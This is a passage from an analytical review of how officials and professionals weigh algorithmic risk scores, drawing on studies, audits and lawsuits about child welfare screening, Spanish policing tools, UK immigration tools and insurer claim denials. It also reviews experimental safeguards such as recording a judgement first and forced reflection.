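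A flat relationship also doesn't prove that the scores had no influence, as the trial by Grimon and Mills suggests. The transcripts are more informative than the regression here. A team that used the score to rethink its choices would probably have done some of that rethinking aloud, and this almost never happened in Douglas County.

The order of events may explain much of this, because a team that has just reached a decision through discussion has a position to defend. A score shown at the start might have had more influence. The tool was also new, and workers might have come to rely on the score after a year of seeing it. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

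The workers also knew that researchers would study the recordings. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that this led to self-censorship, because the workers chatted freely about their personal interests. But someone happy to discuss a hobby on camera might still avoid saying "let's just go with the number".

### Guessing how the tool works

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied Allegheny's staff in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, when the staff had used their tool for about five years. The researchers spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, but only 7 led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. Most of the findings therefore depend on what staff said about their work.

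Most staff knew little about how the tool produced its scores. The county had deliberately told them little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work it out for themselves. Screeners bet informally on what a score would be, and some staff ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's records mattered. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like this made some staff distrust the tool.

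Many of the staff's guesses about the score were right. Earlier reports and younger alleged victims do raise it. Staff also believed that more people on a report meant a higher score, but this is true only of parents and alleged perpetrators, while more children lower the score.

Staff used these beliefs to decide when to discount a score. If separated parents kept reporting each other during a dispute, a screener might attribute a high score to the number of calls. In one case, staff overrode a high score that seemed to come from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. These examples support De-Arteaga and colleagues' suggestion that screeners coped with Allegheny's faulty scores by checking them against other information, although the visits took place years after that fault.

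A screener's explanation for a score may be plausible but wrong. Suppose a report scores 19, and the screener attributes it to the parents' feud. If most of the score comes from the mother's history of substance abuse, the screener has dismissed a warning without looking at the reason for it. One screener admitted that staff constantly assume a single factor is driving the score.

Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) describe a similar difficulty among radiologists, who could not question an AI result that came without reasoning. Allegheny's staff had partly worked around this by changing an input and running the tool again. But that takes time they could have spent on the case, and it works only for inputs they can change.

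The tool could also affect what staff wrote down. One worker was wary of selecting too many types of allegation if they would raise the score unfairly. When a worker leaves out types of allegation for this reason, the supervisor gets a lower score and a less complete account of what the caller said.

### Following a score against one's own judgement

Several Allegheny workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often. An analytics team discussed overrides of high-risk reports at monthly meetings. Staff did not know whether there was an acceptable number, but they believed they had exceeded it in some months. Some said they had agreed with the tool against their own judgement. A supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

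Having to write reasons for overrides added to the pressure. Staff found it tedious, although the designers had intended it to prompt reflection and provide feedback. When staff did get a reply, it often explained why the score had been right, and some gave up commenting. They thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to.

A screener may read the file, compare it with the score and conclude that the score is too high, but send the case for investigation anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts this behaviour when overrides involve paperwork. It is not deference, because the screener still thinks the score is too high. A computer log would show that the screener read the file carefully, and the decision would count as a match in the agreement rate. A researcher would probably have to ask the screener to find out that they disagreed with the score.

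Supervisors also faced pressure in the other direction. Investigators complained about visits that seemed pointless, and supervisors could not easily explain the decisions behind them because investigators don't see the score. One supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare investigators a visit.

The interviews cannot show how often any of this changed a decision, but the pressure didn't stop overrides altogether. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors screened out 21 percent of the children whom the tool's first version had flagged for mandatory investigation.

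### Whether careful reading narrowed the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues combined interviews with decision records to explain why staff investigated Black and white children at more similar rates than they would have by following the tool alone and investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The 13 interviewees appear to be the same people whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed. The records cover reports from August 2016 to May 2018 on which staff had discretion.

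| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |

The researchers conclude that staff reduced the gap by weighing everything they knew about a family and adjusting for the tool's limitations. The interviews support the claim that staff try to do this, but the figures don't show that these efforts narrowed the gap, because careless decisions could have narrowed it just as much.

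Suppose staff had followed the tool for a random 45 percent of children and picked 54 percent of the rest at random to investigate, ignoring the score, the file and the child's race. They would have investigated about 62 percent of Black children and 53 percent of white children, which matches the real figures. Any decisions unrelated to race will make the gap in investigations smaller than the gap in the tool's recommendations, whether or not anyone has read the file.

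The interviews are also an imperfect guide to decisions made three to five years earlier. Four of the nine screeners had been in the job for less than three years, so they could not have made those decisions. The researchers also showed the staff statistics on the racial gap and asked for their thoughts. People who have just seen figures that make their office look fairer than its software are likely to offer a flattering explanation, even if they answer honestly.

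The two papers differ on when screeners saw the score. Kawakami and colleagues describe screeners as using it to make their recommendation, while Cheng and colleagues write that screeners made their recommendation first and then ran the tool. If the second account is right, the score could have anchored the supervisor's decision but not the screener's recommendation on the same report. Practice may have varied among screeners.

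### Resistance in police departments and courts

Child protection workers in both counties mostly accepted that they should use a score. Police officers and legal professionals have sometimes resisted more openly. In fieldwork at a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court, Brayne and Christin (*Technologies of Crime Prediction*, 2021) found that staff in both resented predictive tools because they feared losing their skills and being watched more closely by managers.

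Some resisted by foot-dragging and others by obscuring the data, which *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes as manipulating a system's data to make it useless. People can use either tactic without having a view on whether the score is accurate. An officer who believes that managers will use the tool to monitor officers has a reason to avoid it even if it predicts crime perfectly. A low rate of use may therefore reflect relations with management more than how officers examine cases.

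Brayne and Christin also argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than removing it. The Allegheny worker who chose allegation types with the score in mind is a small example, since leaving a box unticked, unlike an override, requires no written reason.

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. The tool adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, giving a total between 0 and 18. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision. Five called it "useless" or "worthless".

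But the judges never saw the score. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed it from the display. For low-risk and high-risk defendants, the judge's form showed only the words "Additional Information", to suggest ordering a background report. For everyone else it showed "NA". Most judges already had fixed habits about when to order these reports, and nearly half of the judges did not find them useful. A report could take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks because of a computer program.

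Many also knew little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form the recommendation appeared. One did not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Pruss therefore argues that the main explanation is how the state designed and publicised the tool, rather than distrust of algorithms. That seems right, since several judges who disliked the tool were enthusiastic about other risk assessments. It also means that the study provides little evidence about how judges would respond to a number they could see and understand.

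Pruss approached 86 judges, and the 15 who agreed to take part were probably more interested in risk assessment than most. Even they ignored the tool, which strengthens her main finding. She discloses that she has campaigned against such technology, but the commission's own analysis supports her finding. It showed that judges did not change how often they ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

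Her interviews also suggest that people may sincerely deny deferring to a score when they do defer to it, because they see faults mainly in their colleagues. Nine judges remarked, unprompted, that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven said they were better at sentencing than other judges.

Staff in Allegheny said they decide whether to override the tool mainly based on the details of the allegation, but the county's decision records suggest that the mandatory flag influenced them too. Staff may have been describing the overrides they remembered best, since an argument over a high score is easier to remember than a routine decision to accept the default. Interviewers could reduce this problem by going through the files for a random sample of a screener's recent cases with the screener, including cases where the screener agreed with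 the tool.

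## Audits and investigations of systems in use

Researchers usually need an agency's permission to watch its staff, but auditors, inspectors, courts and journalists can examine a system without its operator's invitation. Some of the best-known figures on acceptance rates and time per case come from their work. The people who publish these figures are often campaigning against the system or suing its owner, and the owner often disputes the figures.

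### How often officials accept the score

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, police assess her risk with software called VioGén. An officer asks her a series of questions and enters the answers, and VioGén rates her risk from none to extreme. Officers can raise the rating, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. They choose from the protection measures for that level. At the lowest levels they check on the woman discreetly from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button.

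Spanish police officers accept the VioGén software's risk rating about 95 percent of the time, although the police train them to overrule it when the evidence contradicts it. Spanish officials gave this figure to the New York Times for an investigation published in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may be quite old, since AlgorithmWatch traces it to a 2014 study. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure and concludes that officers leave the decision about protection to an algorithm. Martínez Cristóbal, in a legal article on Spanish risk tools, also thinks that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgement.

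Officers who accept a VioGén rating are not necessarily deferring to it, because the answers they enter affect the score. An officer who is worried about a woman can ask more about a vague answer, or enter the more serious of two plausible answers, and this may raise the rating before the officer decides whether to overrule it. The 95 percent of cases in which officers accepted the rating could therefore include many that they thought about carefully.

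Even so, 5 percent is a small share of ratings to change when so many are too low. Interior Ministry figures show that about 14 percent of the women the software rated at low risk later reported further harm, as did about 8 percent of those rated at negligible risk. If officers raised the ratings of 50 out of 1,000 low-risk women, and all 50 were among the roughly 140 who would report further harm, the other 90 or so would still get only the protection meant for low risk.

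The investigation also cites a judicial review of 98 killings, in which the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. How poorly the ratings performed depends on the share of all assessed women who receive such low ratings. If 80 percent do, these women were killed at about a third of the rate of women rated higher. If only 40 percent do, they were killed at nearly twice the rate, and the ratings would predict murder worse than chance. The review covers only women who died, so it cannot show how many others officers protected by following a high rating or raising a low one.

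Eticas reports that only 35 percent of women knew their rating. A woman who does not know her rating cannot object that it leaves out a recent threat, so the officer loses a likely prompt to look at her case again.

Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that the formula was simple and gave more weight to the factors that research had most closely tied to repeat violence, but he would not disclose it. The ministry never accepted the free internal audit that Eticas had been offering since 2018, so Eticas had to reverse-engineer the tool from outside. In January 2025, after questions about the system's effectiveness, the government announced a major overhaul, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

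Catalan prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. The professionals who decide on parole are free to disagree with it, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that they seem to agree with it in the great majority of cases.

Audits of RisCanvi have focused on its accuracy and fairness, with conflicting results. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* used public reoffending data and interviews with inmates and staff. It concluded that the tool was neither reliable nor fair, and that professionals using it often did not fully understand it. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who defends the tool, told Euronews (2024) that Eticas had analysed data from 2015 and that later changes had reduced false classifications. The audit firm Dribia, which had access to ministry data from 2015 to 2020, found no "serious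 discriminatory biases". The Catalan justice department told Ara that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 found that RisCanvi predicted about as well as similar instruments abroad.

An audit of a tool's accuracy can't show how closely staff study an inmate's case, since careful and careless staff will both usually agree with an accurate tool.

An overall acceptance rate can also hide whether staff override scores more often for a small group when they have good reason to. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) reports that the prisons score requests with a table whose designers studied nearly 1,500 prisoners, only 62 of them women. Margarita Aguilera, a lawyer who works with women prisoners, says that women breach temporary release for quite different reasons from men. Careful staff might therefore override the table far more often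 for women. But if women were 7 percent of prisoners, and staff overrode 30 percent of women's scores and 5 percent of men's, the overall acceptance rate would be about 93 percent, compared with 95 percent if staff overrode 5 percent of scores for both groups.

Spanish police used VeriPol, software meant to detect false robbery reports, on 49,702 complaints in 2019 but only 3,762 in 2022, and later stopped using it, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). Using VeriPol together with other evidence, police judged about 5 percent of the 2019 complaints and about 14 percent of the 2022 complaints to be false. The share may have risen because officers had begun to run the software only on complaints they already doubted. If so, frequent agreement between officers and VeriPol in 2022 would be weak evidence that the software had influenced them.

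### Following a score that staff call useless

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. Staff interviewed each person at a computer. According to GISWatch, the software scored each entry from 0 to 8 and used the scores to assign a profile. The German research institute HIIG reports that the first profile covered 2 percent of unemployed people, the second 65 percent and the third 33 percent. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which offered a lower chance of getting help.

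AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The centres still had to use it, so a high acceptance rate would reflect that requirement more than staff trust in the profiles.

The profiling may have affected clerks' attention before they saw any profile. HIIG reports that the interview questions sounded open but came with fixed answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work. If a man explains that his back hurts and that the only bus to town has been cancelled, the clerk has to fit his account to the list. A busy clerk may stop listening once one answer fits. An override rate would not capture this, because the details that might have justified an override are already gone when the clerk sees the profile. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed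 Person?*, a study of the tool, describes such systems as lenses that make people "legible" to the state.

Clerks who followed the profile were not necessarily following the law, because the algorithm differed from the legislation. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces these discrepancies to decisions made behind the scenes while the algorithm was being developed. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the ground that parliament should have decided which data it could use. That objection did not address how clerks treated individual people.

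### When rejecting takes more work

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what officials should do next about a migrant's case. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, that the tool applies "business rules" to include or exclude records on certain conditions and lists the results in order of priority. Managers can narrow the list to suit operational demands. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation, according to the ICO's decision notice.

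The campaign group Privacy International argues that the Home Office's IPIC system encourages officials to accept its recommendations, because examining one critically and rejecting it takes more work. The group asks what would stop officials with heavy targets and backlogs from accepting them without scrutiny. The Home Office replies that IPIC only makes recommendations and that there are no targets for how many of them officials accept or reject.

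Both could be right, because a target for the number of cases can increase acceptances even without a target for acceptances. Suppose an official has seven hours to review 70 recommendations, or six minutes for each. Reading a case takes three minutes, accepting the recommendation takes one more, and rejecting it takes eleven more, perhaps because a rejection requires a written reason. An official who rejects 20 percent will finish exactly on time. If a backlog raises the daily number to 84, the official has five minutes for each and can keep spending three minutes reading every case only by rejecting no more than 10 percent. The rejection rate would then fall by at least half, even though the recommendations had not improved.

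If accepting and rejecting both took three minutes, the higher target would still make the official read faster, but it would no longer favour acceptance. The extra work of rejecting therefore leads an official who is short of time to agree with the tool, as override paperwork does in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

Privacy International also objects that officials can change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one. This rule might instead make officials more careful before accepting, because they know an acceptance soon becomes hard to undo. But an official who mainly wants to clear the list has a reason to accept, because an accepted recommendation is less likely to be reopened.

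Outsiders have little chance of checking how many recommendations deserve rejection. In November 2024 the regulator ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of the business rules under an exemption for the operation of immigration controls (ICO, 2024). Privacy International's next step was to file a complaint in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool that reviews electronic monitoring (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). The complaint is about how the department processes migrants' personal data, so a ruling on it might not reveal how closely officials read the cases.

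### Green applications

An earlier Home Office system, the streaming tool, sorted visa applications by risk before an official read them. Green meant the lowest risk. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, by the inspectorate ICIBI, examined the work of two decision centres. The inspectors were concerned about "confirmation bias", meaning that officials who saw a green rating might then read the application in a way that supported approval. They said the department's routine quality checks did not account for the risk of this bias when officials approved green applications.

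A check that focuses on disagreements with the score can easily miss cases where officials wrongly agreed with it. For example, officials might approve 970 of 1,000 applications rated green, 20 of them wrongly, and refuse 30. Managers who reviewed only the 30 refusals would find none of the wrong approvals. If they reviewed a random 10 percent of the approvals, they would expect to find about two. Reviewing only the refusals would also give officials a reason to approve when in doubt.

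In *HO Response Entry Clearance Operations Croydon and Istanbul*, the Home Office rejected this part of the recommendation and disagreed that streaming determined whether an official issued or refused a visa. But a colour can influence how an official reads an application without determining the result. For example, an official could skim most green applications and still refuse 3 percent of them.

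The Home Office suspended the tool in 2020 after legal action by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove, as EIN recounts. Its replacement also routes applications to different workflows. ICIBI inspectors later found that the replacement appeared to comply with equality law (*An inspection of visit visa operations*).

The workload remained after the streaming tool's colour ratings were removed. EIN reports that the visa operation had over 1,400 staff and processed more than 1.29 million visit visa applications in the first nine months of 2022. That is about 920 applications per employee, or roughly five every working day. Some employees presumably did other work, so those making decisions must have handled more. An inspector who timed their reviews in 2022 would probably have found them short, and the streaming tool could not have been the cause.

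### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The US insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to check claims for tests and treatments. Cigna says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed jointly with the patients suing it, that the system sends a claim to one of its doctors if the diagnosis code does not match those its policy lists for the procedure. It says the doctor can approve the denial after reviewing the two codes, the policy and other basic information on the claim. The patients say that doctors signed off denials in batches without evaluating each claim.

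A 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Courthouse News adds that a single doctor would deny as many as 60,000 claims a month. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours in total, and 60,000 would take 20 hours.

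Very different ways of reviewing can produce an average like this. A doctor who approves 50 denials with one click after a minute's work has averaged 1.2 seconds per claim. The doctor may have glanced at the whole list, or examined two claims for half a minute each and ignored the other 48. Either way, it is very unlikely that the doctor weighed the facts of all 50.

Cigna says the figure is inaccurate and would not support the patients' case even if it were right. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and says it has used PxDx to facilitate payment for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments. Its lawyers also argue that doctors could rely on coverage policies that already reflected the medical evidence, and that they would reverse a denial on appeal if someone sent information showing the treatment was necessary.

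Without a comparison to how Cigna handled these claims before PxDx, it is unclear how much the system reduced doctors' attention to them. If doctors used to spend five minutes on each claim, PxDx removed almost all of their attention. But if Cigna used to pay such small claims automatically, doctors gave them no attention before either, and patients lost out because the company began to deny the claims.

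A longer look might also have changed little, given the information the doctors had. A doctor who sees only the codes that the system has already compared may find a software error by reading them for a minute, but can't learn why the patient's own physician ordered the test. That would require checking the medical record or making a phone call. A rule requiring 60 seconds per claim could greatly improve recorded review times while leaving denials nearly the same.

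The court has not decided whether Cigna's process was lawful. At the end of March 2025 it dismissed the main claim for benefits but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue. It also dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, their insurance claims had never gone through PxDx. They may have blamed the system for decisions it played no part in, so even a sincere complaint is not reliable evidence of which tool affected a case. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) also reports the order.

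Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Under the proposed timetable, arguments over the class would run until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

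### UnitedHealth's predicted stays

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need. In 2023, naviHealth's staff had a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, and they risked discipline if they missed it. These details come from internal documents and appear in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The news site STAT first exposed the tool in November 2023.

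If the 1 percent target applied to each patient, staff could depart from a 20-day prediction by less than five hours. If it applied to a caseload, one long stay could use up the whole allowance. An employee with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, has 1,000 predicted days and an allowance of ten. After letting one patient stay ten days longer than predicted, the employee must hold the other 49 to an average of 20 days, however slowly they recover.

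Such a target can lead staff to agree with the tool even if they don't trust it, much like the pressure that Allegheny's staff described. Replacing the prediction with a 20-day target for every patient might lead to similar decisions, or to worse ones, because the target would ignore differences between patients.

UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, says only medical directors make coverage decisions and that they follow Medicare's criteria, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The company says a support team uses the tool to suggest care and help families plan. This answers the charge that software issues the denials, but it doesn't rule out pressure at an earlier stage if the team subject to the target prepares the cases or chooses which ones reach a medical director.

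The claim that the tool has a "90 percent error rate" also comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won about 90 percent of the time, but that only about 0.2 percent appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials that nobody reviewed. The share of wrong denials could therefore be anything from 0.18 percent to 99.98 percent. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 90 percent is probably too high. A reversal may also rest on new evidence, in which case the first decision was not necessarily careless.

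Reversal rates are high beyond nH Predict too. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that about 95 percent of the denied nursing stays that patients appealed were eventually approved in a federal review, compared with 97 percent for requests processed by naviHealth. The two-point gap is a poor measure of the tool's effect, since the wider group may include naviHealth's cases. But the similar rates suggest that a high reversal rate has more to do with how these insurers deny care, or with who appeals, than with nH Predict.

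The litigation against UnitedHealth may eventually provide better evidence. In February 2025 a judge ruled that federal law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims, but let two claims based on their insurance contracts proceed. In March 2026 the court granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* reports that the order covers records on whether UnitedHealth designed the tool to override doctors' judgement. On 1 September 2026 the court let the company amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Humana, which also used the tool, faces a similar suit.

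### Staffing, targets and the score

Organisations often introduce a score because they have too few staff for the work, and they tend to set targets at the same time. Investigators who then find very short reviews can't tell whether the score, the shortage or the targets caused them. The table gives invented times per case for an office with a score, a daily quota, both or neither.

| | No quota | Quota |
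|---|---|---|
| No score | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Score | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |

An investigator who compares the office before and after it adopted both the score and the quota will see the time per case fall from 12 minutes to 6. The score accounts for only one or two of the lost minutes, and the quota for the other four or five. A campaign that removed the score but left the quota would restore one minute per case.

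The figures could also show the opposite pattern. Staff might resist a quota when there is no score, but meet it easily once they can use a score as an excuse to skip the file. Neither the quota nor the score would then do much harm alone, so it would make little sense to ask how much of the damage came from each.

Investigators usually examine a system after something has gone wrong, such as a killing or a refused treatment. Offices where staff have time to check scores and often correct them are seldom sued. If most scandals come from overworked offices, the published cases will make scores look more harmful to attention than they are in offices with enough staff.

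Changing one part of a system while the rest stays the same would provide a cleaner test. The Home Office suspended its streaming tool in 2020, but the pandemic also disrupted travel and visa work that year, so the effects of the suspension are hard to isolate. UnitedHealth's records are more promising. If naviHealth changed its 1 percent target from one year to the next while nH Predict stayed the same, the lengths of stay would show how far staff had been responding to the target.

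## Ways of keeping attention on the case, and how they have been tested

Each safeguard acts on a different cause of lost attention, so one that stops people from skipping the file may not help a screener who fears blame. Safeguards that change what people see on the screen, and when, have the best experimental evidence. Those that change how an office works mostly rest on indirect evidence or argument.

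### Recording a judgement first

Staff who must record a judgement before seeing the score cannot use it as a reason to skip the file, and it should anchor them less. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Software estimated how likely each finding was and flagged in red those it rated at 60 percent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the estimates and flags from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the software's output.

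Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71 percent of the flagged findings, compared with 65 percent for those who answered before seeing them (p = 0.07, one-sided test). A comparison of findings just below and just above the flagging threshold is more convincing. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. For those who answered before seeing the flags, the shares were 25 and 40 percent. They hardly changed their answers after seeing the flags, so most of this 15-point difference probably reflects how visible the findings were. The difference was 13 points larger among radiologists who saw the flags from the start, and those 13 points are a better estimate of the flags' influence.

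That influence was mostly on minor findings. When the software flagged something that needed immediate care, the two groups reported it about equally often (67 and 65 percent).

The drawback of answering first was that radiologists rarely changed their answers afterward. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5 percent of the answers that differed from the software's. The software was right 94 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for radiologists who saw its answers from the start and 90 percent for those who answered first, so both groups rejected some correct advice. Answering first seemed to help when the software was wrong and to hurt when it was right, but the experiment was too small to establish either effect.

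Radiologists who answered before seeing the software's output did not take noticeably longer, and both groups spent about three minutes per image. But those who answered first found the software useful for 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent in the other group (p = 0.11). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, much as returning to an interrupted task does. The Douglas County teams also saw the score after reaching a view, and they rarely changed their minds.

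People do sometimes revise a recorded decision. In the German mammography study, radiologists changed their minds after nearly half of the safety-net alerts. Those alerts appeared only when the software strongly disagreed, whereas the veterinary radiologists had 33 estimates to go through per image. An agency could try the same approach by recording the team's decision first and showing the score only if it strongly contradicts that decision.

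### Making people stop and think

Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing functions for ways to interrupt a quick decision, such as asking for a first answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of them in an online experiment with 199 members of the public. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI suggested answers but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

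Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Results for the three delays did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
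| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Best answer to the whole task, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forced reflection made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. It also did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, participants found the ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67 percent with forced reflection. Participants gained 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong and lost about 5 on the rest. If those differences held for other tools, forced reflection would lower overall accuracy whenever the tool was right more than about four times in five. This estimate is rough, and the five-point loss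 may be due to chance.

Participants found the systems with forced reflection more complex and liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking was significant only among people who said they enjoy hard thinking. Those people also gained the most on the whole task, so the staff who benefit most from such a design may also be the most likely to complain about it. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An agency that chooses a display by asking staff which they prefer could therefore pick the one that makes them least likely to notice the AI's errors.

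### Dividing the work

An agency could let the software decide the clear cases and have people check only the rest. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in their fact-checking experiment. They first had 1,501 people judge statements with the AI's prediction visible, and used the results to work out which statements to automate. They then used about 2,000 new participants to compare several arrangements. The table shows average time and use of outside sources across all statements, counting those the AI decided alone as zero.

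| Who decided | Accuracy | Seconds per statement | Participant used outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, without the prediction | 68.9% | 48 | 69% |
| People, with the prediction | 72.3% | 45 | 63% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without the prediction | 74.7% | 16 | 22% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the prediction | 74.9% | 20 | 27% |

In the best arrangement, the AI decided alone when it rated a statement less than 33 percent or more than 69 percent likely to be true. People who judged these statements themselves were less accurate than the AI, even though they could see its prediction. When the AI rated a statement 50 percent likely to be true, people were right 62 percent of the time, so their judgment still helped. The AI would have been about 73 percent accurate if it had decided every case.

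When people who judged every statement were shown the AI's prediction, they spent about 8 percent less time, used outside sources 9 percent less and clicked a search link 11 percent less. They responded more strongly to confident predictions. In the first stage, people spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave even odds.

For the statements that people kept, seeing the prediction raised overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is well within the range of chance. This result supports McLaughlin and Spiess's suggestion to withhold middling scores, since a prediction near even odds gives a professional little information.

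The argument for automating the clear cases is much weaker in child protection. The fact-checking AI read the statement it was judging, but the Colorado tools never read the allegation, so automatically closing low-scoring reports would close some that clearly alleged abuse. The experiment also counted every error equally, although failing to visit a child in danger is much worse than making an unnecessary visit. And the families whose reports the software closed would get no human attention.

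The best division of work also changes as the software improves. The AI in the experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in 2026, people should still judge some statements, but dividing the work would be only negligibly more accurate than using the AI alone. An agency that divided work this way would have to re-estimate the thresholds with every major update.

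### Changing how the office works

Hiding why a case was selected is meant to keep reviewers from searching for evidence that confirms the reason. Reviewers may look for fraud if they know that software flagged a claim for it. Without that knowledge, they have to start from the claim itself. Allegheny already hides the score from its investigators, but this has led them to complain about visits that supervisors could not easily explain.

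Hiding why a file was sent for review works only if reviewers also receive files that the software did not flag, because otherwise they can infer that every file was flagged. If the unflagged files are chosen at random, the office can also use them to estimate how many serious cases the score misses. But adding them makes serious cases rarer. If 20 percent of flagged files and 2 percent of unflagged files are serious, 11 percent of an equal mix will be serious. The experiments on rare targets suggest that reviewers would then search each file less thoroughly, so the office should add only as many unflagged files as it needs to hide the reason and make the estimate.

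If officials had to explain acceptances as fully as overrides, agreeing with a recommendation would no longer save them paperwork. But an official who accepts 950 of 1,000 recommendations would need almost 16 hours to explain those acceptances at one minute each, and staff would probably start to copy and paste their reasons. Requiring explanations for a random 10 percent of all decisions, both acceptances and overrides, would take less than two hours and still treat the two equally. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, lists written reasons and supervisor approval for overrides among the practices that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate.

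Feedback on outcomes should help people learn when the score is wrong. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement but still relied too much on their own information. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so we can't tell whether the feedback helped. An agency also hears more about needless investigations than about reports it wrongly closed. If it passes on only the outcomes it happens to hear about, its screeners could learn to close more reports.

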